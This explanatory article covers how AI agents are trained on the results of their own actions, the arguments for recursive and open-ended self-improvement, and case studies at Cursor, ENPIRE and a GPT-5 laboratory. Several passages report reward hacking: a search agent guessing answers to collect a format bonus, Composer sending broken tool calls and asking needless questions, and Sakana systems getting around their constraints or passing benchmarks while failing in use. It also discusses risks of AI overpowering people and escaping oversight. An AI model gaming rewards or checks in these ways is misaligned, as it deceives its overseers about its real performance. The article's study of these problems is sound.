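# Closed-loop training of AI agents in real environments and the case for open-ended self-improvement

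## What does it mean to train an AI agent in a closed loop?

Closed-loop training trains an AI system on the results of its own actions. The system acts, a program or instrument records what happened, and that record becomes the next training data, with no person labelling each step. Developers already train coding agents partly this way, because a computer can automatically check whether a program works. Some researchers and companies want to go much further. They propose that agents should learn mainly by acting in the world and should produce the training of other agents, and that this process should continue without an end point set by people.

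In this field, an agent is usually a large language model that runs in a loop. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, counts a model as an agent when it runs inside a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone calls it once without them. The code, prompts, tools and memory around the model make up its scaffold.

### A coding agent and its reward

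Suppose an agent has to fix a bug. It receives a description of the bug and can act only by sending typed commands to a sandbox, an isolated computer that holds the program's files. The sandbox returns whatever each command printed, and the agent uses that output to choose its next command. It lists the files, edits one, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a published recipe from Amazon for training an openly available model, uses this set-up for its coding agent, with episodes of tens to hundreds of commands.

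Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, has a standard vocabulary for the parts. The sandbox is the environment, meaning whatever the agent acts on and gets observations from. The observations are partial, since the agent sees the output of its command and not the whole state of the machine. The policy is the rule that gives each possible next action a probability, given what the agent has seen so far. In a language-model agent that rule sits mostly in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The reward is the number that training tries to make larger. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, write the goal of training as

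$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $s_t$ and $a_t$ for the state and the action at step $t$, $R$ for the reward, and $\gamma$ for a factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the coding agent almost every term of the sum is zero. One reward arrives, at the end.

That reward comes from a verifier, a program that checks whether the attempt succeeded. In *Li²SAO* (2026), another paper on training coding agents, the verifier opens a fresh copy of the project, applies the agent's changes, restores the original test files and runs the tests. The reward is 1 if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do, and 0 otherwise. A grounded reward like this one measures what the action caused, rather than someone's opinion of the action beforehand.

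Restoring the test files matters because otherwise an agent that weakened the tests would get the same reward of 1 as an agent that fixed the bug. Getting a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward is called reward hacking. The agent doesn't need to intend to cheat, because training makes whatever behavior preceded a high reward more likely. Chang and colleagues found a small case while training an agent to answer questions by searching the web. They had added a bonus for stating a final answer in the right format, and the agent learned to get it by guessing without searching. They removed the bonus and gave a positive reward only if the agent had used a tool successfully at least twice. They acknowledge that an agent could still make two pointless searches and then answer from memory.

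### Imitation, ratings and outcomes

Language models first learn by imitation. Developers train them to predict the next word in a huge body of mostly human text, then on worked examples of good answers. Imitation is an easy way to teach a model many things, but it doesn't test whether an answer works. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, argues that imitation also limits a model to the level of its examples and keeps it from finding better methods that no person has used.

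In learning from human ratings, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The first model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Each episode is usually a single step, with one prompt and one response. The reward model is also easy to exploit, because the first model can find answers that the reward model scores highly but people would not.

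Reinforcement learning from outcomes rewards a model by checking its results instead of predicting people's opinions of them. DeepSeek's January 2025 experiment made the method famous. DeepSeek took a model that had only learned to predict text and, without first training it on worked examples, gave it mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with test cases. Over about five million attempts, its average score on AIME 2024, a contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek chose not to use a learned reward model for these problems because it had seen such models lead to reward hacking in large runs. The resulting model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek brought back worked examples and preference rewards to fix this.

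Most developers therefore combine the methods. Chang and colleagues first trained their model to imitate about nine million examples, many of them written by other AI models rather than people, and then put it through seven stages of reinforcement learning. They used a learned preference reward last so that the policy would have less time to exploit it. Their coding-agent stage raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, from 65.6% to 67.8%, but after two further stages the finished model was back at 65.6%. The coding-agent stage was short, with about 4,000 tasks, and each reward required starting a sandbox and running a test suite after a long episode. Grounded rewards for agents take a lot of time and compute, and a short run may add little to a model that is already strong from imitation.

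### From rewards to a change in the model

A reward of 1 is hard to interpret without a baseline, because on an easy task every attempt earns it. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trained a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops that network and compares several attempts at the same task with one another. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls GRPO the workhorse of training on checkable rewards.

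Let the agent try the bug four times, and let the first and last attempts pass the tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1 and their mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the mean, is also 0.5. GRPO gives each attempt an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The four attempts get advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) calculates them this way, averaging the squared distances over the whole group. Chang and colleagues instead divide the sum of the squared distances by one less than the group size, which would give ±0.87 and the same direction of learning. Training then makes each word fragment in the passing attempts more likely and each one in the failing attempts less likely, but limits how far a single update can move any probability. Every fragment in an attempt gets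 the same advantage, so a pointless command in a successful repair also becomes more likely, and this averages out only over many attempts. The updated policy makes new attempts, and the loop repeats.

If all four attempts pass or all four fail, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group gives no update to the weights. A group of four contains both a success and a failure 87.5% of the time if the agent succeeds on half its attempts, but only about 4% of the time if it succeeds on one in a hundred. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that an agent with success rate $p$ needs an average of $\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$ attempts before it has at least one of each. That is 3 attempts at a 50% success rate and about 100 at either 1% or 99%.

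This is why tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard. When Chang and colleagues ran their search agent eight times on each candidate question, it always solved 31.4% of them and never solved 15.5%, so it could learn nothing from nearly half of them at that point. *DAPO* (2025) made it common practice to discard the attempts on such tasks and draw other tasks until the batch is full. As the policy improves, it starts to solve some tasks it had always failed, so the filter also produces a rough curriculum. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the filter pushes training towards a narrow range of medium-difficulty problems and discards the hard ones from which the agent might gain most, so it makes more attempts at those instead. Neither approach creates new tasks. *DAPO* also found that the number of fully solved tasks keeps growing during training, so a fixed stock gradually becomes less useful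 and training needs a source of harder tasks.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes its own problem when the reward is noisy. The search agent's reward came from a language model that graded answers and sometimes gave partial credit inconsistently. In a group of 16, a lone success gets an advantage of +3.75 whether it beat the rest by a full point or by a tenth of a point that the grader might have awarded by accident. Chang and colleagues trained the agent with and without the division. Its scores on held-out questions during training ranged from 55.8 to 64.8 without the division and from 49.7 to 58.7 with it.

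### Where the experience goes

GRPO stores experience in the model's weights, but an agent can also store it in its scaffold. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair, the weights and the scaffold, either of which can change as a result of what the agent has done. The scaffold contains both memory and code. Memory holds notes, past cases and files. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), for example, a repair can run longer than the model's context window, but the agent can still use what it found earlier because the files in its workspace remain after older messages drop out. Changing the code is more drastic, because every later task starts from the altered program. An agent might add a tool that runs only the relevant tests.

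Only changing the weights is training in the ordinary sense. Ren and colleagues point out that it fits standard reinforcement learning, where a policy improves on a fixed problem, while editing the scaffold changes what the agent can see and do, and therefore the problem itself. Memory and code changes are better described as learning without training. They are quicker and easier to undo, and a person can read them, which is hardly possible with a few billion changed weights. The distinction is not quite sharp, because the memory work just mentioned trains the weights so that the agent uses its files better.

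### Three proposals that people run together

Some researchers propose that agents should get their experience from real environments. A real environment is one that nobody built for training and where actions have real consequences, such as a working laboratory or a service with live users. The sandbox doesn't qualify, even though its rewards are grounded, because nothing outside it changes when the agent breaks something. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, have made the best-known case for learning from the world. There is also a practical motive. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest that if good human text runs short, data from agents' own interactions, simulated and real, may fill the gap.

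A separate proposal is to have AI systems create the training tasks. In *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), AI agents turn public software projects into tasks with tests for other agents to attempt. The pipeline accepts a task only if a reference solution earns the full reward and an untouched workspace earns zero. Self-play, in which a system learns from games or tasks set by itself or its copies, is another example. Neither approach needs a real environment, and people can still decide what the tasks are for.

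Growth with no human-set goal is the most radical of the three ideas. Chen and colleagues contrast bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside standard, with an open-ended process that also changes the standard or the method of improvement. Nearly all the papers they surveyed describe bounded self-refinement. They also use "closed loop" more strictly than most, for systems that generate, validate and apply their own improvements with no human review. The coding agent does not meet that definition as long as people audit the results and decide what to release.

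The proposals can be pursued separately. A company could spend years training an agent on live customers to meet one fixed sales target, and an open-ended process could run entirely inside a simulator. Success with one is therefore weak evidence for the others. In much of the public argument, people overlook this and cite the achievements of agents in sandboxes as support for the promise of agents that grow without limit in the world.

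### Self-improvement and recursive self-improvement

The coding agent improves itself in a modest sense, since its own attempts supply the data that make it better. But the training algorithm, the tasks and the tests don't change, so the thousandth update works the same way as the first. Recursive self-improvement is improvement that also makes the system better at producing the next improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits this definition to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) suggests checking for it by asking whether a change that the system keeps alters how the next improvement comes about.

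*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter standard for recursive improvement. A system must help build a successor that can make the next improvement of similar size with less work, or a bigger improvement with the same resources, and this must continue from one successor to the next. For example, if a five-point gain took 1,000 hours of computing, it would be recursive if the improved system could find a comparable gain in 800 hours, but not if it needed 1,000 again. A rising benchmark score is not enough to show that improvement is recursive. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that revised its own scaffold and scored better afterwards. Whether that improvement was recursive depends on how the revision affected later revisions.

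The idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine that far surpassed people in all intellectual activities could design a better machine, because designing machines is one of those activities. The better machine could then design one better still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restates this as a chain of premises. The boldest is that a system somewhat above human level would soon lead to one far above it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the feedback can run through a research effort of people, agents, automated tests and computers, provided that each round adds to the capacity for the next, so the argument does not require a single program that rewrites itself.

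How much of this exists today depends on the definition. Genewein and colleagues count AI as part of a recursive loop if it speeds up AI research or produces better training data for its successors, and they think AI is plausibly producing such data already. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the narrower definition in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a different survey from Chen's with the same main title. They find that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, have improved how they produce later ones, but that existing studies do not establish self-improvement that accelerates reliably.

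## Why do advocates want AI to learn from the world and grow without a fixed goal?

In the April 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argue that AI agents must learn from the world because they have little left to learn from people. The argument for endless growth without a human-set goal is older and comes from researchers who tried to reproduce the inventiveness of biological evolution on a computer.

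### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton argue that in mathematics, programming and science, AI developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human material good enough to improve a strong model. That material also can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. Human ratings don't solve the problem, because if experts score an agent's proposals before anyone tries them, the agent can't learn a strategy that the experts underrate. Developers therefore need data that gets better as the agent does. As an agent gets stronger, it soon has nothing left to learn from examples generated by a fixed method, but if it acts in the world, it reaches new situations as its abilities grow.

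Advocates' main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Advocates also cite AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found strategies that changed how people play. Professionals might well have given those strategies low scores if they had judged the moves in advance.

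According to the essay, future agents would differ from chatbots in several ways. They would have long streams of experience instead of short conversations, so a health assistant could follow someone's sleep and diet for a year and drop advice that hadn't worked. They would act on and observe the world through software, sensors, telescopes and laboratory robots as well as text. Their rewards would also come from results in the world. A language tutor might learn from its student's exam results, and an agent working on climate change from measured carbon dioxide. People could still supply such rewards by reporting a result they had experienced, such as how a cake tasted, instead of predicting it from the recipe.

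The fourth difference is that agents' reasoning need not resemble human thought. Silver and Sutton point out that an agent trained on expert reasoning from 1,000 years ago might have explained physics in theistic terms. To surpass those experts, it would have had to predict the results of its actions and check those predictions against what happened.

All this supports the proposal for real environments, but the essay's evidence comes from elsewhere. AlphaProof learned from a proof checker and AlphaZero from board games, where a bad move harms nobody. Their success is good evidence that a grounded reward can take a system past its human examples, but much weaker evidence that heart rates or exam results could do the same. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier game-playing agents never progressed from one precise reward to the many unclear ones of real life. They propose that users choose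 the goals and that user feedback adjusts the reward as the agent learns, so they aren't arguing for growth without any goal.

The main weakness of the argument is that someone has to decide what to measure. The essay lists profit, likes and exam results among the available signals, and an agent can raise any of them without doing the good that people wanted. A poorly chosen signal limits an agent, just as a poor rater does. Human ratings may also set a higher limit than the essay suggests, because people can recognize good work that they could not do themselves. Mathematicians, for example, can often check a proof that they could not have found.

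Sutton has since gone further, calling synthetic data (training data generated by programs) "a big mistake" in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at the company Oak Lab, base this on what they call the big world hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, partly because it contains other agents, so an agent can only approximate it and must keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Any simulation is tiny compared with the world. Javed adds that people have to decide which synthetic data is good. For example, to generate data for a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat, experts would first have to work out how such a drone should fly.

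This supports training in real environments but counts against having programs invent the training tasks. The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed answered that large teams of engineers had to keep correcting those simulations to match real roads, and that an agent should build and correct its own simulator instead. He concedes a lot here, since he accepts simulation as a way to learn and disputes only who should maintain it.

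### Was human data running out?

Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing". Overall progress has not slowed since. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) gives reasons for caution about METR's report: Anthropic commissioned it, redacted the most useful evidence and was about to sell shares to the public.

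The essay's claim was about imitating human data, so faster progress overall does not refute it. Reinforcement learning on checkable results, which DeepSeek made famous a few months before the essay appeared, has become a standard part of training, and in that respect Silver and Sutton were right about the direction.

They were less right about people becoming marginal. The blog post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a data industry worth about $10 billion that sells training environments to AI companies. For example, an expert in cross-border company buyouts designs a simulated office with documents, spreadsheets, a task and criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of such environments. Developers may be running short of useful text, but they still depend on human expertise, now for designing tasks and tests. Because these environments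 are simulations with human-set goals, progress in them provides evidence for learning from outcomes but little evidence about learning in the real world.

### What makes a system open-ended?

Advocates of endless growth need a way to tell real invention from mere change. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test in which an observer tries to predict the series of things a system produces, such as scientific papers, aircraft designs or game strategies. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable.

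Suppose a student tries to guess what is in each of a series of textbooks. The numbers below, invented for illustration, give the size of the student's error.

| Books read so far | Error on book 3 | Error on book 4 | Error on book 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | – | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | – | – | 1 |

The errors grow along each row, because later books are harder to predict from what the student knows now. That is novelty. They shrink down each column, because every book the student reads makes the later ones easier to predict. That is learnability. If $\ell(t,T)$ is the error on item $T$ after the observer has seen $t$ items, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance, the two conditions are

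$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

The first condition is that something harder to predict always comes later, and the second is that more experience always helps with prediction. A television showing static fails the first, because once the viewer knows the dots are random, nothing on the screen is more surprising than anything else. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels fails the second, because earlier channels don't help predict the next.

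Hughes and colleagues argue from this definition that superhuman AI must be open-ended, because a system that outdoes every person across many tasks has to find solutions that are new to people. A model trained on a fixed body of data can't keep producing new solutions forever, because an observer who had learned everything in the data would eventually stop being surprised. The system therefore has to form ideas, test them against evidence and add the results to what it knows, much as scientists do. They allow that the distinction is less clear for current models, since developers retrain them on new data that includes the models' own interactions.

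Their examples show how hard it is for a system to cover a wide range of tasks and also keep producing new things. They count AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that were new to experts and could teach them something, but it could only play Go. AdA, an agent that trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks in a simulated 3D world, was much broader, but its novelty began to level off after about a month. POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that run them, would stop producing anything new once its agents could cross every terrain its settings allow.

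The argument also has a gap. AlphaGo meets the definition of open-endedness while pursuing one fixed goal, winning at Go, so even if superhuman AI has to be open-ended, it doesn't have to be free of human-set goals. The argument gives much stronger support to the proposal that AI systems should generate their own training tasks, since both AdA and POET stopped making progress when they ran out of new tasks.

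A system can also become too advanced for its observers to learn from. Hughes and colleagues note that an average Go player eventually can't learn anything from AlphaZero's strange style, and from then on the system is not open-ended for that player. A superhuman system could stop being open-ended for everyone in the same way. Hughes and colleagues also consider this a safety problem, because people can't direct work they don't understand, and they argue that developers should not build an open-ended system that people can't keep up with.

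### Searching without an objective

The more radical claim, that a goal can hinder progress, goes back to Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley. In a 2011 paper, they evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through mazes. When selection favored the robots that finished closest to the exit, evolution got stuck in dead ends near it and solved the harder maze in only 3 of 40 runs. It solved that maze in 39 of 40 runs when selection instead favored robots that finished somewhere new, regardless of the exit.

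Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, write the quantity that novelty search maximizes as

$$\Phi(\theta) = \text{dist}(b_\theta, \mathcal{B}_{\text{archive}})$$

where $b_\theta$ is the behavior of a policy with settings $\theta$, and the archive holds the behaviors found so far. The method works in the maze because the route to the exit first leads away from it. Lehman and Stanley think that many inventions are like this. Engineers developed vacuum tubes for radio and telephony, and the tubes later made electronic computers possible, but a search that kept only what looked like a better computer would have thrown them away. Stanley and Lehman call such intermediate discoveries stepping stones.

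This argument supports growth without a fixed goal more directly than the others here, but the experiment still relied on human choices. Lehman and Stanley measured novelty by where the robot finished, which is what matters in a maze. When they opened part of the outer wall, so that a robot could keep finding new places by wandering away, novelty search mostly failed too. The real world is also unbounded, so an agent there could produce trivial novelties indefinitely. Momennejad and Raileanu criticize the stepping-stone approach for a different reason. They argue that existing systems can replay a stored skill in a similar situation, but seldom break it into parts that they could recombine for an unfamiliar one.

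In a 2019 paper, Jeff Clune, a researcher in the same tradition, turned these ideas into a plan for building general AI with "AI-generating algorithms". Such an algorithm would design the neural network, its learning method and its training environments, all of which researchers usually design by hand. Clune argued that learned solutions have repeatedly replaced hand-made ones in machine learning. He also pointed to evolution, which produced human intelligence from simple beginnings without a plan.

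Evolution shows that such a process can work, but it took billions of years and a whole planet. Hughes and colleagues hope to shorten the search by using language models, which have learned from human text what people find interesting, to choose which variations to pursue. If that works, the plan would take far less time and computation, but it would also rely on human data, which the process was supposed to go beyond.

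### Arguments against restraint

Sutton opposes central control of AI, though the arguments above don't settle how freely AI systems should run. In public talks, he has compared calls to pause AI research or cap computing power to calls to control what people may say or do, and has argued that both come from fear. He argues that people with different goals prosper by cooperating without a central authority that makes them share one goal, and he thinks people and AI systems could live together in the same way.

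Decentralized cooperation has an impressive record among people, but it works partly because no individual can overpower everyone else and because courts and police deal with many cheaters. An agent far more capable than people might gain more by taking than by trading. Sutton's argument is therefore most convincing for a world of many agents of roughly equal power, but in their essay he and Silver look forward to agents that far surpass people.

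Hughes and colleagues make a more moderate argument for continuing. Nobody can predict what an open-ended system will discover, so nobody can list its dangers in advance, and safety measures will have to adapt as problems appear. That is a good reason not to rely only on rules written beforehand, but adapting works only if people can still respond after each failure.

Richard Socher, the chief executive of the start-up Recursive Superintelligence, says in Xataka's *Richard Socher, CEO de Recursive y experto automejora recursiva* that there is no path by which AI ends humanity. People who run AI laboratories disagree about this. According to Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese introduction to recursive self-improvement, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has publicly said that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep expanding at full speed.

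### What three companies plan to build

The Tokyo company Sakana AI set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement in 2026. Its plan begins with models designed from the start to act as agents. These would power an automated scientist, which would design better models, until agents write and test the code of the models they run on. The company wants to do this with modest computing power, so that self-improvement becomes "a public good rather than a winner-take-all asset". Self-improvement that needs little computing power would spread the benefits more widely, but it would also be harder to monitor.

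Sakana has published more than the other two companies. With academic partners, it used a language model to invent a method for training language models on preferences and developed the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code. Another of its agents won a programming contest against 804 people. Its AI Scientist runs experiments and writes papers, one of which passed the first round of review at a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. Sakana also reports that its systems have found ways around their constraints and made changes to themselves that passed benchmarks but failed in use.

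Recursive Superintelligence plans to build AI that improves AI and then extend the method to other sciences, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. In its launch statement, the company promised "open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". Tim Rocktäschel, who leads the company with Socher, co-wrote the open-endedness paper with Hughes. But Socher told Xataka that even a fully self-improving system would work towards rewards and goals that people had set.

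The company's first results, in Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), fit that description. Its system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment and uses the result to choose the next one. The team gave it three targets, and it set a new record on each:

- **Training a small language model in five minutes:** the system reduced the model's prediction error from 0.9372 to 0.9109 bits per byte of text, against a previous best from a community of people and their agents.
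- **Training a small model to a fixed standard as fast as possible:** it reduced the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.
- **Speeding up 235 programs for graphics processors:** it raised the average score from 0.699 to 0.754, where 1 is the estimated limit of the hardware.

The automated system made real improvements in AI research, but people chose the targets, and the company picked tasks with quick, clear measurements. It is also uncertain how far such gains carry over to large models. Prime Intellect tested 18 models on a similar speed contest in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* and doubts that methods found this way would scale or be used in real training.

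Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has the most ambitious aim. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes him as wanting an "endlessly learning superintelligence" that discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself. Its investor Sequoia Capital says in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the agent will learn without any human text or examples, "in a world built to teach it". Silver says in *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* that simulations will let researchers see how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones. His co-author Sutton, by contrast, regards every simulation as far too small. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*, describes a $1.1 billion funding round, senior hires from Google DeepMind and a computing partnership with Google Cloud, but no research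 results.

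## How do agents learn from real environments today?

AI systems already learn from real environments, but in much narrower settings than Silver and Sutton describe. Three well-documented cases involve a code editor with live users, a group of robot arms and an automated biology laboratory.

### A code editor that trains on its users

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI models. SpaceX bought the company that makes it in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build in November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The company described its training methods before the sale.

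Its simplest loop trains Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with an example. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

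$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's length and of possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Training follows the policy gradient, the direction of change in the weights that most increases the average reward:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, R(s,a)\right]$$

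Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model assigns to action $a$ when the code is in state $s$. The formula holds only for actions that the current model chooses, so after every update Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect their reactions before the next update. At more than 400 million requests a day, this takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the benefit was that the model showed users fewer suggestions they didn't want.

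Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Each cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several new versions in a day. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from sessions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, and uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights. It then runs coding tests to check that the new version isn't worse, and releases it.

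In a trial on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and latency fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor doesn't give the underlying rates. The training rewarded something close to lasting edits and satisfied users, so the trial is weak evidence that Composer improved at programming in general.

Composer also found shortcuts. Cursor originally threw away any record in which the agent called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by sending a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It would have edited less and less if Cursor hadn't changed the reward. Both shortcuts worked because doing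 nothing useful scored better than trying and failing. Cursor had deliberately given Tab the same incentive, but an agent can't stay silent when a user has asked it to do something.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also makes it harder to hide, because users want working code and notice when they don't get it. That is true of failures users can see quickly. But user reactions had not prevented the excess questions, which Cursor discovered through its own monitoring. If a hidden bug surfaced a month later, any user feedback about it would arrive much too late for a five-hour cycle.

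### Coding agents that train robots

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026) ran a loop on physical robots. Researchers from NVIDIA and two American universities built eight stations, each with two robot arms, cameras, a computer and a coding agent. The agents used existing language models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Their tasks included pushing a T-shaped block into position (Push-T) and plugging pins into 4-millimeter holes.

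Robot training usually needs a person to put the objects back after each attempt and judge whether it worked. In ENPIRE, coding agents first automate both jobs with human help. From a few minutes of recorded successes and failures, an agent writes a program that gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. For pin insertion, the program combines camera images, the gripper's height and the force on the gripper. An agent also writes a reset routine that picks up a pin and holds it over the hole, so that practice concentrates on the hardest part. Once people are satisfied with both programs, the researchers lock them so that an agent can't raise its score by rewriting the reward program.

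From then on the agents work on their own. Each one reads research papers, picks an idea, changes the training code, and runs trials on its robot. It then studies the logs and videos to decide what to try next. It can write control rules as code, train a neural network to imitate demonstrations, or use reinforcement learning. The agents also copy successful changes from one another.

This loop updates the robot's policy and the code that trains it, but not the weights of the language models doing the research. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that learning to grasp more reliably doesn't enable a policy to edit its own training script. The improvement is a property of the whole experimental procedure. The agents did pass on some experience by writing a summary of what had worked for pins, which helped them train robots to insert graphics cards.

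Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 99%, but they allowed up to eight tries in each trial, so the figure doesn't mean that the robots nearly always succeeded the first time. The tries weren't independent, because the policy could react to its previous failure, but if they had been, a policy that succeeded on only 44% of single tries would have reached 99%. Xiao and colleagues reasonably argue that recovering from mistakes is a skill a useful robot needs.

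One robot took about five hours to master Push-T, and eight took about two. For pins, the time fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. The eight robots were less efficient, however, using about 16 robot-hours on Push-T instead of five. The agents' token use also grew faster than the number of robots, partly because they spent more time reading one another's work.

The project page for NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* shows how individual ideas affected the success rate for pins. The most useful change of method, penalizing the policy for straying too far from the demonstrations, raised the rate by 10.8 percentage points. But another rise, of 12.5 points, is labeled "Re-evaluate". The graph tracks the best success rate found so far, so measuring again can raise the line but can't lower it, and part of the climb may be luck.

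### A laboratory where GPT-5 plans the experiments

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents and chemicals instead of in living cells.

In each round, GPT-5 designed plates of 384 tiny wells, with 78 different mixtures on a plate and four copies of each. A program rejected designs that the machines couldn't carry out. Robots combined the ingredients, let them react, usually for 20 hours, and measured how brightly each well glowed, since the test protein is fluorescent. GPT-5 wrote notes on the results and designed the next round. Six rounds took six months and tested almost 30,000 mixtures on 480 plates.

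The cheapest mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published method, and produced 27% more protein per liter. It is unclear how much of this came from the feedback, because the results improved sharply in the fourth round, after several other changes. Ginkgo's staff had improved the cell extract and the DNA, and GPT-5 had received internet access, data-analysis software and the paper describing the previous record. There is some evidence that GPT-5 contributed useful ideas, because it had already suggested several of the cheap ingredients that made the previous record possible. The results also kept improving in the last two rounds.

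GPT-5 learned in this loop without any change to its weights. Smith and colleagues note that the laboratory produced enough data for reinforcement learning, but they used the data to find better mixtures rather than to train a better model. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes another laboratory agent that accumulates experience from physical experiments without training.

The result is also narrow. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that it covers one protein and one production system, and that people still had to improve procedures and handle chemicals. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, only six appeared in amounts visible in a standard test. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that automated laboratories existed before language models were used in them. The models add flexible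 planning but still depend on the robots, instruments and procedures that engineers built.

### What makes the real world hard to learn from

Time is the most obvious obstacle. Developers can run many sandboxes at once and much faster than real life, but they can't speed up a 20-hour chemical reaction. Slow feedback usually means little data, which makes real progress hard to tell from luck. A robot with a true success rate of 80% will often score between 74% and 86% over 50 trials, so an agent can easily keep a change that had no effect. Cursor has far more data, but Jackson and colleagues still find users' reactions so noisy that each update needs a large batch.

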